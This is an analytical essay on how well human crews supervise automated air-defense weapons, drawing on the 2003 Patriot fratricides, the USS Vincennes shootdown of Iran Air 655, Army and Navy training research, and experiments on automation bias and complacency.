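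Replaying the accidents of 2003 would not be enough, because crews learn a known fault as one more routine once it is in the syllabus, and may miss the next fault because it looks different. After about three uses with the same group, trainees also recognize a scenario and start tailoring their actions to it. A serious program therefore needs a large and growing stock of scenarios, which take skilled people a lot of time to write.

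Hawley and colleagues want operators to calibrate their trust in the computer by learning what causes its errors and which situations bring them out. Developers would have to test the system until it fails and report the results honestly to the crews. Hawley and colleagues admit that even well-prepared operators may not manage to adjust their trust this way, and they call for much more research.

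Feedback matters as much as the scenario. An expert should watch the crew closely, explain afterward why each decision was good or bad, and then let them try again. Psychologists call this deliberate practice. Much of the unit training the laboratory observed was closer to free play, in which crews fought a simulated battle without close supervision or useful criticism. A crew that shot down the right target for the wrong reason could leave such an exercise more confident in a bad habit.

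Examiners should test crews on the whole job, using benchmark scenarios of known difficulty, instead of checking off tasks one by one. Crews would also learn to back each other up and share information, as airline crews do in the teamwork training called crew resource management. This would have been relevant in the F-18 case, where the person giving the order and the soldiers carrying it out needed the same understanding of the mode.

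Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist cited by the laboratory, estimated that reaching even the lowest level of expertise in a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time effort. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. A US Patriot officer could qualify as a tactical control officer in about eight months, and an enlisted soldier as a tactical control assistant in about nine. More than half of the enlisted soldiers' 19-week course covered maintenance.

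Israel, which also operates Patriot, took at least 31 months to train a fully qualified control officer. Candidates first served as enlisted operators, returned to school several times and spent a year as junior officers who could not serve on crews answering real alerts. After certification, they took periodic practical exams and lost their alert status if they failed. American air traffic controllers for high-altitude and long-distance flights needed 28 to 40 months, starting with four months at an academy that had about two instructors for every student.

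These comparisons show that other organizations considered the American timetable too short for similar work, but not that longer training prevented errors, because the laboratory did not compare how often Israeli and American crews misjudged a track. The Israeli total also includes leadership courses and ordinary duty in a unit, and the estimates of practice hours do not come from missile crews. Hawley and colleagues say that neither organization necessarily has the right answer and that the proper length of training is a matter for experiment.

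### The PDB-6 test unit

The Army soon had a chance to do better with Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software package meant to correct many of the problems that had appeared in 2003. A Patriot unit trained on it from the fall of 2005 to the summer of 2006 to prepare for an operational test, and the laboratory's staff observed the training.

The unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Hawley lists familiar causes: the trainers concentrated on getting through the schedule, gave too little attention to the air battle, set inadequate standards, used unsuitable methods and provided poor feedback. During the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Test planners often rewrote events to work around what the crews could not do, which made the test a poorer measure of how the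 system would perform in a real battle.

This was the Army's ordinary training, so the result is little evidence of whether the laboratory's alternative would have worked. It is also hard to separate the crews' failings from the software's. As Hawley notes, when testers do not know how skilled the participants are, a bad result may reflect the system, the people or both. He does not count the errors or compare the crews with a better-trained unit. Still, the episode shows that finishing a course is a poor measure of competence, even three years after two fatal accidents and with researchers watching.

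The official evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided, yet the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. Hawley notes that when a test reveals a defect in equipment, the program manager must submit a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. If the defect is in training, however, the evaluator can only inform the commands responsible, which don't have to respond.

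Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a later, small demonstration of the laboratory's own approach. His team and the Air Defense School gave soldiers from an operational Patriot unit simulators, new instructional modules and expert instructors who used deliberate practice. He reports that the training worked well and that participants responded positively. The article gives no scores or control group, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The Army then allowed units to acquire the simulators but did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part.

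The Army also changed the weapon by adding a control called Weapon Safe. When it is on, operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. Some units had still been putting launchers on standby to prevent automatic launches, and Weapon Safe replaced this workaround. It directly addresses the problem in the F-18 case without relying on anyone to remember what "ready" means in a particular mode. Hawley was mildly surprised that such design changes kept creating a need for more training, because crews had to learn new procedures. But better equipment can also remove some errors that training would only make less frequent.

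### How Patriot soldiers ranked their own problems

A decade later, researchers working for the Army asked soldiers what was hardest about supervising the system. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators. Each soldier sorted cards describing eight problems from the research literature by how much harm each problem could do to a mission, from 8 for the worst to 1 for the least serious. The published averages leave out three participants.

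| Problem | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
| Inability to understand and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Insufficient understanding of one's own role in the battle | 5.1 |
| Attentional tunneling (fixing on one thing and neglecting the rest) | 4.8 |
| Insufficient mode awareness | 4.3 |
| Difficulty identifying tracks | 3.8 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 |
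| Double-hatting (doing two crew members' jobs at once) | 2.8 |

The top score supports the laboratory's main claim. Soldiers said they could learn which settings to change without learning how the changes affected the system. They gained much of their deeper knowledge by studying on their own, especially on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. When the researchers asked which one skill would most improve performance, the most common answer was knowledge of the system, followed closely by critical thinking.

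The low score for automation bias is surprising, given that the laboratory blamed it for the 2003 accidents. Most soldiers said the Army had stressed the danger so heavily that they would not simply defer to the computer on a firing decision. If they were right, the training had improved. But highly experienced soldiers said operators could still rely too much on the system in other ways, and the warrant officers who specialize in air defense tactics ranked the problem higher than other groups did.

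Drzymala and colleagues suggest that automation bias often results from ignorance. An operator who does not know that a maintenance fault degrades the radar's ability to identify threats has no reason to question its output. If so, soldiers may have ranked the cause at the top and one of its effects near the bottom, which would make the two results consistent.

Each soldier had to rank all eight problems against each other, so a low score does not mean that a problem is rare or harmless. The soldiers were also judging potential harm, and the researchers did not compare their answers with how they performed at the console. Automation bias is especially hard to measure by self-report, because people who trust a machine too much generally believe their trust is justified. The rankings are good evidence of where soldiers felt unprepared, but much weaker evidence of what would cause the next accident.

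The sample was also small, and the researchers say its groups were too small for meaningful statistical comparison. Still, it suggests who had the most knowledge. The 15 operators averaged 2.9 years of Patriot experience, while the eight trainers averaged 13 and the four evaluators 10.2. Trainers would be expected to have served longer, but this gap means that the people most likely to recognize an unfamiliar fault were often not the ones assigned to the console.

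The researchers proposed seven changes to training:

- Develop standard measures of supervisory skill, to supplement outcomes such as whether the crew destroyed the missile.
- Teach operators why the system behaves as it does, including its limitations.
- Give them an early understanding of how the crew, the system and higher headquarters fit together.
- Have crews work through scenarios away from the equipment and discuss the indirect consequences of their actions.
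- Teach established teamwork methods, so that new crews do not have to discover them by trial and error.
- Show crews which data and messages they need to understand the situation, and where to get them.
- Train soldiers in each other's roles before they deploy.

Most of these measures closely resemble what Hawley and his colleagues had recommended more than ten years earlier. The first is new in emphasis and may be the most useful, because a crew can protect the right aircraft by luck, and an examiner who records only the outcome will not notice the luck. The interviews helped to identify these measures, but the study did not test whether any of them reduced errors. The soldiers also said that crews on deployment may watch their screens for 12 to 24 hours at a time and that units seldom practice such long watches at home, a problem the list barely addresses.

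### What stood in the way

Personnel turnover undermined even good training. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that Patriot units were "very turbulent places", partly because of two wars but largely because of the Army's normal system for moving people between jobs. A soldier might leave the console just as the training was starting to work. Hawley and his colleagues suggested copying Army aviation, where warrant officers can spend their careers building expertise as pilots, while commissioned officers go on to staff and command posts.

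Longer training also has drawbacks. If the Army took 31 months to qualify an officer instead of eight, it would have to recruit more people or accept fewer crews, and it needed Patriot crews overseas. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) describes growing pressure across the services to shorten initial schooling and send people to units sooner, which it links to cost and to the demand for soldiers ready to deploy. In its reports, the laboratory argues that inadequate training can cancel out the value of expensive equipment. It does not estimate what the better training would cost or how many accidents it would prevent, though commanders could reasonably have asked for both figures.

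The training program of the 5th Battalion, 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment, shows how far a unit could go within these limits. Soldiers had to master the basics and fight a low-intensity battle within 90 days of arriving, pass Table VIII in a medium-intensity battle by day 180, and complete Table XII in a high-intensity battle by day 270. Hawley and Mares praised this structure because it moved from simple to complex problems and tracked each crew's progress. They objected to the time allowed, and urged the battalion to keep developing its crews' expertise after the last deadline. They also wanted independent checks on quality, since busy units tend to skimp on instruction and evaluation.

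Command climate is harder to change through a training schedule. Hawley contrasts Patriot units with "high-reliability organizations", such as nuclear submarines and air traffic control centers, which do dangerous work with very few accidents. These organizations study near misses for signs of a deeper fault and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. Patriot's leaders had received such warnings from the Gulf War and from operational tests but kept trusting the system. Commanders were telling crews to trust the computer, so a junior operator trained to question it would have had little support.

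### What the Army changed

The Army accepted much of the criticism. Hawley thinks the most important change was that it acknowledged the system is not always right. The Army also added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in training, and began teaching soldiers how to query the system to check its classification of a track. These steps address the Tornado accident fairly directly, although a crew with less than ten seconds may not have time to query the system.

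By 2017, however, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and most of its changes were additions to the old curriculum. Crews still moved on before they were truly proficient. In tests of new software, incidents like those of 2003 kept happening, particularly when operators faced unscripted events they had not trained for. After a Patriot test around 2010, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, Michael Gilmore, also said that the system's growing complexity required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

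The Air Defense School and an Army headquarters office had also asked for help, so Cobb and colleagues looked for a better way to identify what operators of complex systems need to learn. They found that Patriot training was still based on breaking the job into separate tasks, which tends to leave out how a crew coordinates and decides. They recommended adding an analysis of teamwork and of what distinguishes experts from novices, and in March 2014 the school approved the method for a trial on Patriot's air battle training. Their account of Patriot's problems draws heavily on Hawley's reports, so it does not independently confirm them. In a 2015 follow-up, *Alternative Front End Analysis for Automated Complex Systems*, Drzymala, Buehner and colleagues noted a growing literature that finds task analysis alone insufficient for such systems.

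The U.S. Army Research Institute did develop one product to teach judgment, the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer. Its computer-based lessons show new control officers and assistants how experts approach complex, poorly defined problems. Such lessons can reach many soldiers cheaply and could pass on some of the trainers' 13 years of experience, but they cannot replace practice with a full crew under time pressure.

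The Army has been moving to a more demanding system, the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects Patriot's radars and launchers with other air defense equipment and gives commanders a single picture of the sky. That could help a crew catch a false track, because a second sensor might show nothing there. But operators also have more equipment to understand, and an error can spread in more ways. Cobb and colleagues warned that the combined workload could overwhelm decision-makers, especially during a long transition in which soldiers would have to use old and new equipment together.

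In 2018 South reported in Army Times that William Lamb, a former battery commander working for Northrop Grumman, which makes IBCS, had told a meeting that training was "still focused on the individual weapons system". Lamb expected IBCS to change that, and said its tests were producing data on how people interact with it, which the Army could use to design better courses. The repository of failures and near misses proposed in the Senate committee's 2026 defense bill would serve a similar purpose for autonomous weapons generally. It would help close the kind of gap Hawley described from before 2003, when testers knew about Patriot's classification errors but the crews did not.

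Hawley himself has become less confident that training can solve the problem. In 2006 and 2007 he and his colleagues set out in detail how to produce a competent supervisor. Ten years later he wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone overseeing a nearly autonomous weapon, and that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still wanted the deeper training, because armies will go on using such weapons and some attacks leave them no alternative, but he expected that accidents like those of 2003 could still happen.

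## Two arguments for relying less on the operator

Other critics share Hawley's doubts about training and conclude that armed forces should depend less on operators. Some want to make weapons safe through their design and through limits on where, when and against what anyone may use them. Others think human intervention often does more harm than good, and would let machines act alone in more situations.

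### Why people struggle to monitor reliable machines

The case for limits owes much to a short paper about factories and aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating a job can make the human part of it harder. The argument goes step by step:

1. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. Nobody has checked that the leftovers add up to a job a person can do.
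2. Most of what remains is watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People watch badly. Experiments from 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour.
3. An alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.
4. The operator often cannot check the machine's decisions anyway. Engineers install a computer because it weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can. An operator who cannot repeat the calculation in time can only ask whether the answer looks acceptable.
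5. Taking over requires skill and an up-to-date picture of the situation, and people get both by doing the work. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. Someone who must step in within seconds has no such preparation.
6. The operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong. That calls for more skill than usual and a lighter workload than usual, and automation tends to supply neither.

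The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so they may need the greatest investment in operator training. Making these systems fail more often to keep operators alert would not help, because the operators would stop trusting them.

Bainbridge wanted to keep the operator and recommended simulators, short spells of manual control and better displays. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, however, she wrote that only a reliable automatic response is adequate. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Supporters of limits on weapons argue similarly that if a crew will have only seconds to decide, the protection for friendly aircraft has to be in place before the crew starts work.

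The comparison with industry is imperfect because operators can safely shut down many factories, whereas shutting down a missile battery leaves people exposed to attack. The fourth step is also weaker than it looks. A crew member can know that a friendly transport is due at three o'clock without calculating better than the computer, which may not have the flight schedule. The steps about attention and skill are claims about how people perform, and Bainbridge supports them with only a handful of studies, none of weapon crews.

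### Control that exists only in name

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, applied the argument to weapons. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defense systems and examined accidents involving four of them: Aegis, Patriot, Buk and Tor-M1. They conclude that human control has become meaningless in some situations, because operators formally have final authority but lack the time, information or understanding to exercise it.

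Several of the weapons in the catalogue defend a ship or base against missiles at close range. In automatic mode, these weapons reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. To prevent a wrong engagement, an operator would have to complete all four steps of an override in that time.

Bode and Watts set three conditions for real control besides the ability to abort. Operators must know how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around them, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary for this, but "not a panacea".

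One of Bode and Watts's cases is the Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian Tor-M1 crew shot down over Tehran in January 2020. According to Iranian officials, the air-defense network had warned its crews that cruise missiles were coming. The operator tried to get permission to fire, could not reach anyone, and had about ten seconds to decide. Some commentators blamed a badly trained crew. Bode and Watts answer that snap decisions like this are a normal part of operating air defenses, and that blaming the crew draws attention away from how armies have divided the work between operator and computer. They think this division came about gradually, as armies gave the computer a few more tasks with each upgrade and governments came to accept the reduced human role without openly debating it.

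The study shows how little time operators may have. It cannot show how often they fail, because Bode and Watts chose cases that had ended in disaster. Their catalogue also relies partly on manufacturers' publicity, which may exaggerate what a weapon can do.

Two recent papers make a similar complaint about AI that only gives advice. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for the habit of mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, without explaining what that person can see or change. It cites Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025), who argue that the oversight mechanisms modern AI needs are often underdeveloped or missing. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how military commanders' oversight could weaken. Software ranks and filters the options before a commander sees them, and the pace of operations leaves little time to look for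 others, so the commander still decides, but mostly among the machine's suggestions. Both papers argue their case without measuring how much judgment people lose.

Ukraine's Avengers software, for example, can pick out up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera footage, according to *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief opinion article on the war. People still check the targets, but *Human vs. Machine* asks when exhausted analysts start to "rubber-stamp" them. Twelve thousand a week is about one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst could not review them properly, but 20 analysts working at once would have about 17 minutes for each. The article does not say how many analysts there are.

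It does suggest treating approval rates near 100 percent under heavy load as a warning sign. Such rates would be a good reason to investigate, but analysts who check carefully would also approve nearly everything if the software were nearly always right. To distinguish careful checking from routine approval, a supervisor would have to insert known errors and see whether the analysts caught them.

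### The case for fewer human interventions

Supporters of more automation start from the same human weaknesses but worry instead that a stressed operator will reject a machine that is right. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 paper by H. W. Sinaiko, who found that people let a computer do most of the work when they were not busy, but overrode it much more often when they were. If this holds for weapon crews, they will intervene most when they have the least time to think. The quotation does not include how many of those overrides were mistakes.

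Wilson and colleagues describe broader evidence from a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks, and also when the AI alone was better than the person. So if a weapon's computer identifies targets better than its crew does, adding the crew's judgment could make the results worse. But an armed force would have to know in advance which was better, and that could change if an enemy learned to fool the computer.

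### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The best-known case of people misreading a system whose data were correct is the downing of Iran Air Flight 655. On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, shot down the airliner near the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry behind the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second what Aegis tracked.

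The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran and Iraq were at war, and the year before, an Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. New rules then made clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the July 4 weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that military and civilian aircraft shared. That morning, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The ship was fighting them when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, on a routine flight to Dubai.

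The encounter lasted about seven minutes from the first radar contact:

- **Start:** Aegis detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. Standing guidance told American ships to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy".
- **2 minutes:** The crew began radioing warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. No one answered.
- **3 minutes:** A sailor reported an IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and another labeled the track "F-14" on the ship's large display. One of the ship's guns jammed. To keep the other pointed at the gunboats, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.
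- **4 minutes:** The ship told headquarters that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer said it might be a commercial flight, and Captain Will Rogers acknowledged him.
- **5 minutes:** The aircraft passed the 20-mile point. Rogers held fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.
- **Just before 7 minutes:** A sailor whose job was to pass on information about air tracks began reporting that the aircraft was descending toward the ship. He reportedly ended up shouting.
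- **7 minutes:** Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner about 40 seconds later, eight miles from the ship.

The tapes contradicted much of what the crew believed:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,000 feet at launch | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | 445 knots |
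| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760, as the control tower had instructed | Also Mode II, code 1100, a military signal |
| Aircraft type | None, since Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |
| Flight path | A normal commercial route, inside a 20-mile-wide airway | Off the usual route and turning to attack |

The military IFF code probably came from another aircraft. The sailor checking IFF had aimed the equipment at the airport and had to move its search area by hand to follow the airliner. If he didn't move it, the equipment could have picked up a military plane on the ground.

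The investigators never found a satisfactory explanation for the false reports that the airliner was descending, but a change of track number might account for the false speed. Aegis had first called the airliner track 4474, then switched to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate was using for it. The old number passed to another aircraft, which Bode and Watts identify as an American A-6 landing on a carrier. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have seen that plane's altitude and speed. The tapes show that one operator did so for five seconds, when the plane was flying at 448 knots.

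The correct altitude appeared on a small readout at the sailor's own console and on another in front of the officer advising Rogers on the air threat. That officer passed on the reports without checking his readout. Rogers was watching the gunboats on a large display that could not show live altitude. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who studied the case suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what is happening reject or misread whatever does not fit.

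The senior officers who reviewed the findings disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the reported descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably was not, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for a ship in combat and not responding to its warnings. If Crowe was right, an accurate altitude report might not have saved the airliner.

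The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, noted the aircraft at 11,000 feet and decided that it was not a threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. People could therefore interpret the contact correctly, though conditions were easier for Sides because it was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying toward it.

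Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported in 1988 that, according to leaked findings, the crew was at fault and not Aegis. Crowe agreed that Aegis had performed as designed, but also recommended that the large displays show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A busy crew is more likely to miss a vital fact if the design puts it on a small readout.

It is also unclear whether Aegis would have done better alone. One of its active rules labeled unknown tracks as "assumed enemy" if they flew very high and at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. The airliner was far too slow for this rule to apply, but so would be an F-14 attacking at ordinary speed. Since Aegis could not distinguish aircraft types, a rule broad enough to cover the F-14 might have covered the airliner too.

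### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

Crist suggested that the Navy study how stress affects crews on complex warships and build measures of human performance into its battle simulations. The Navy's main research response was a program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers put naval officers and teams through simulated encounters with ambiguous aircraft, much like the one the Vincennes had faced. Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas collected the results in a 1998 book, *Making Decisions Under Stress*.

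The program worked on both displays and training. Officers under time pressure often matched a contact to a familiar pattern, or built a story that explained the clues they had. Such stories can be dangerous because officers may reinterpret contrary evidence to fit them, for instance by taking a pilot's silence as a sign of hostility. TADMUS researchers therefore designed a prototype display that showed a contact's recent movements and the evidence for and against its being a threat. They also developed exercises that introduced stress gradually, and debriefings in which teams learned to find and correct their own mistakes.

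Bode and Watts write that seven years of research after the shootdown led to changes in the Aegis displays, meant to remove obvious sources of error. They add that some specialists still doubted whether even the best crew could handle so much data under stress. The Navy had seen people misread correct information from the system, and it chose to make that information easier to read rather than take the decision away from them.

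### Saturation attacks and jammed links in Ukraine

A newer argument for automation comes from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine designed its Octopus interceptor drone to destroy incoming Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that when many drones arrive together, requiring approval could kill more soldiers and civilians than letting a supervised system fire immediately under preset rules.

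Suppose 60 drones arrive over ten minutes and one operator needs 15 seconds to approve each interception. The operator can approve 40, and the other 20 get through even if every decision is correct. Adding operators or letting one person approve a group of targets at once would help.

The enemy can also jam the radio link that a remote operator depends on. A drone that needs approval then cannot attack, and the operator cannot call off an attack. Some drones therefore navigate through jamming or steer themselves during the final approach. The Cipher Brief says that systems that choose their own targets are still rare.

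This is the best case for acting without approval, because delay is clearly harmful and the targets are uncrewed. But it holds only if someone has kept crewed aircraft out of the area or the interceptor can reliably tell them from drones. Hitting a helicopter by mistake would kill its crew, not just waste ammunition or destroy a friendly drone. The article still calls for human control of slower decisions with higher stakes.

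### Replies to both arguments

A great advantage of limits is that they do not depend on anyone's attention at the critical moment. If nobody switches on an automatic weapon near an airport, it cannot shoot down an airliner there, however tired the weapon's crew is. But limits can be wrong. People had decided in advance to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, and that guidance took no account of civilian flights. Crist had it corrected only after the shootdown. In Tehran, the operator was supposed to get permission before firing, but that safeguard failed when he could not reach his superiors.

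Stricter limits can also leave a force unable to defend itself. Crowe noted that air corridors covered more than half of the Persian Gulf, and that an attacker might choose to fly in one. A ban on firing into them would have protected Flight 655 but also given Iranian pilots a safe route to American ships. Since no rule fits every situation, someone has to recognize when a limit no longer makes sense, which takes much the same skill as recognizing when a machine is wrong. Bode and Watts acknowledge that air defenses already operate under limits on targets, places and times, but they still consider how people and machines work together to be the decisive element.

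That one crew ignored a correct reading does not show that human overrides do harm on average. The crew misread the Aegis data and started the attack themselves, so they were not overriding a decision by the system to spare the airliner. A navy worried about a repeat could restrict crews' power to start an attack while keeping their power to stop one. The Tornado shootdown of 2003 supports human intervention, since the Patriot crew accepted a false classification and an override would have saved the aircraft.

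The historical record is also skewed toward wrongful shootdowns, which lead to investigations, while a correct decision to hold fire may leave no trace. The day before the Vincennes fired, another American ship, USS Halsey, warned away an Iranian F-14. Crowe's review covered this in one sentence. The known cases are therefore not enough to determine whether intervention helps on balance.

### Four factual questions

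The official policy, Hawley's case for deeper training and both arguments for relying less on the operator all depend on the answers to four questions:

1. **Can operators notice that a system is wrong, without also rejecting it when it is right?** If they miss most errors, the case for limits becomes stronger. If they reject many correct decisions, so does the case for automation.
2. **Does training make them better at this, including with errors they have never seen?** Official policy and Hawley's program both need it to.
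3. **Do they keep the skills they need to take over?** Bainbridge's argument predicts that they will lose them without regular practice.
4. **Do they have enough time, and a working means, to stop the system?** Where they do not, even a perfect judgment comes too late, and the choice is between trusting the machine and not using it there.

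## Can operators notice that a system is wrong?

People spot a failing machine quite reliably when watching it is their only task, but much less reliably when they are also busy with something else and the machine has behaved the same way for a while. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed this in 1993 and described their results as the first empirical evidence of how automation-induced "complacency" affects performance.

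In the main experiment, 24 volunteers worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a drifting target centered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most of the faults. When it missed one, the volunteer was supposed to notice and correct it.

For some volunteers, the automation caught a constant share of the faults, either 87.5 percent or about 56 percent. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The two groups' results diverged after about 20 minutes. Volunteers whose automation kept changing caught roughly 82 percent of the faults it missed, compared with roughly 33 percent for volunteers whose automation stayed the same.

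Parasuraman and his colleagues then gave volunteers only the gauges to watch. The volunteers now detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So the failures in the main experiment had been easy enough to see, but the volunteers had been looking at the other tasks, which obviously needed their attention.

Weapon crews in combat are usually occupied with other tasks, like the busy volunteers. The Vincennes crew had the airliner's correct altitude on two small readouts while the ship was fighting gunboats. The result is a good argument for giving at least one person no job except checking the machine. But the sessions lasted only half an hour and the automation failed several times in each, so they are a poor guide to how that person would do on a 12-hour watch.

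### What a missed failure proves

Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who later ran a similar experiment with 120 non-pilots, define automation-induced complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people monitor industrial plants, objected to measuring complacency by missed malfunctions. A person watching several instruments has to divide their time between them, and it makes sense to look least often at the one that seldom needs attention. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, and the operator's other duties make a glance every 30 seconds the best schedule. An operator who follows that schedule correctly will still miss two out of three faults.

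To prove complacency, researchers would have to record where operators look and compare it with the best possible schedule for where to look. The reason operators miss failures matters for training. A commander can tell careless operators to be more careful, but if operators have too much to look at, the commander has to reduce their work, add people or move the important information to where they are already looking.

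In the 1993 experiment, the automation also failed often enough for everyone to learn that it could. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) tested a harder and more realistic case, in which the automation failed only once per session. People were more likely to miss the failure if it came late, after the automation had worked well for a long time, and if they had other tasks to do.

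The first error after a long reliable run is the hardest to catch, and people tend to be more watchful afterward. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. An average over many failures therefore overstates how well operators would catch the first one. With an air-defense weapon, that failure may kill someone before operators become more watchful. Extra watchfulness doesn't fully protect against later failures either. In 2003, Patriot units were on guard after shooting down the Tornado, but they still shot down the F-18 because of a different fault.

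### Following bad advice

Other experiments test whether people reject a wrong recommendation, which is closer to the job of a crew in semi-automatic mode. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 participants matched enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. In some conditions, the computer only organized the relevant information. In others, it ranked the possible pairings or recommended the best one. Its output was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

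People decided faster with correct help from the computer than they did unaided. At 80 percent reliability, wrong recommendations hurt accuracy more than wrong information did, presumably because people who had only information still had to work out an answer and sometimes noticed that it made no sense. At 60 percent reliability, both kinds of help did harm. The researchers concluded that designers who cannot guarantee a reliable recommendation should let users inspect the underlying data.

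The finding is awkward for armed forces, because they would buy the more reliable aid and the recommendation is the feature that saves time. But the sample was small, and even the more reliable aid was wrong one time in five. A fielded weapon would presumably be wrong much less often, so its crew would have less reason to doubt any single recommendation and far less practice at doing so.

Experience does not eliminate the problem. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) tested air traffic controllers with an aid that warned of conflicts between aircraft. With a reliable aid, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did by hand. With an imperfect one, their performance on this main task fell significantly. An aid that missed conflicts may have done more harm than one that raised false alarms, but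 the difference was marginal.

The controllers seemed to realize that the imperfect aid was worse, because they felt more confident about working without an aid than controllers who had the reliable one. Their performance still suffered. To save an aircraft, a controller has to know when the system is wrong, which is harder than knowing that it is unreliable.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, most of them from outside the military. They found that people's expertise, their knowledge of AI and the effort needed to verify an answer all affect how much they over-rely on it. Explanations from the AI often made people more comfortable with its output without making their decisions more accurate, and confusing or misleading ones could increase misplaced trust. For a weapon's display,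 making each classification quick to check is therefore more promising than explaining it.

### The arithmetic of rare errors

Experiments on complacency mostly count the failures people miss and leave out the times people override a system that is working correctly. When the system is seldom wrong, these mistaken overrides can easily outnumber the correct ones.

An operator who catches most of a system's errors can still increase the total number of errors if the system is rarely wrong. In an illustrative case, a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 5 are wrong. Its operator catches 80 percent of the wrong ones and rejects 5 percent of the right ones, which results in 4 correct overrides and about 50 mistaken ones. Including the 1 error the operator missed, the total is about 51 errors, compared with 5 if no one had checked the system.

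If the operator still catches 80 percent of the wrong recommendations but rejects only 0.5 percent of the right ones, the mistaken overrides fall from 50 to 5. Nearly half of all overrides are now correct. Training that taught the operator to catch every single error, but left the rate of mistaken rejections at 5 percent, would have achieved far less:

| Operator | Wrong recommendations stopped (of 5) | Right recommendations rejected (of 995) | Share of overrides that are correct |
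|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| Catches every error | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Makes a tenth as many mistaken rejections | 4 | 5 | 45% |
| Same skill as at the start, but more reluctant to override | 2.3 | 5 | 32% |

The last row shows why an instructor cannot get the improvement just by telling operators to override less. Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well an operator can tell right recommendations from wrong ones and how much doubt the operator needs before rejecting one. Under its standard assumptions, an operator who catches 80 percent of errors and mistakenly rejects 5 percent of correct recommendations will catch only about 46 percent of errors after simply becoming reluctant enough to cut mistaken rejections to 0.5 percent. To keep catching 80 percent at that lower rate of mistaken rejections, the operator has to get better at telling right recommendations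 from wrong ones.

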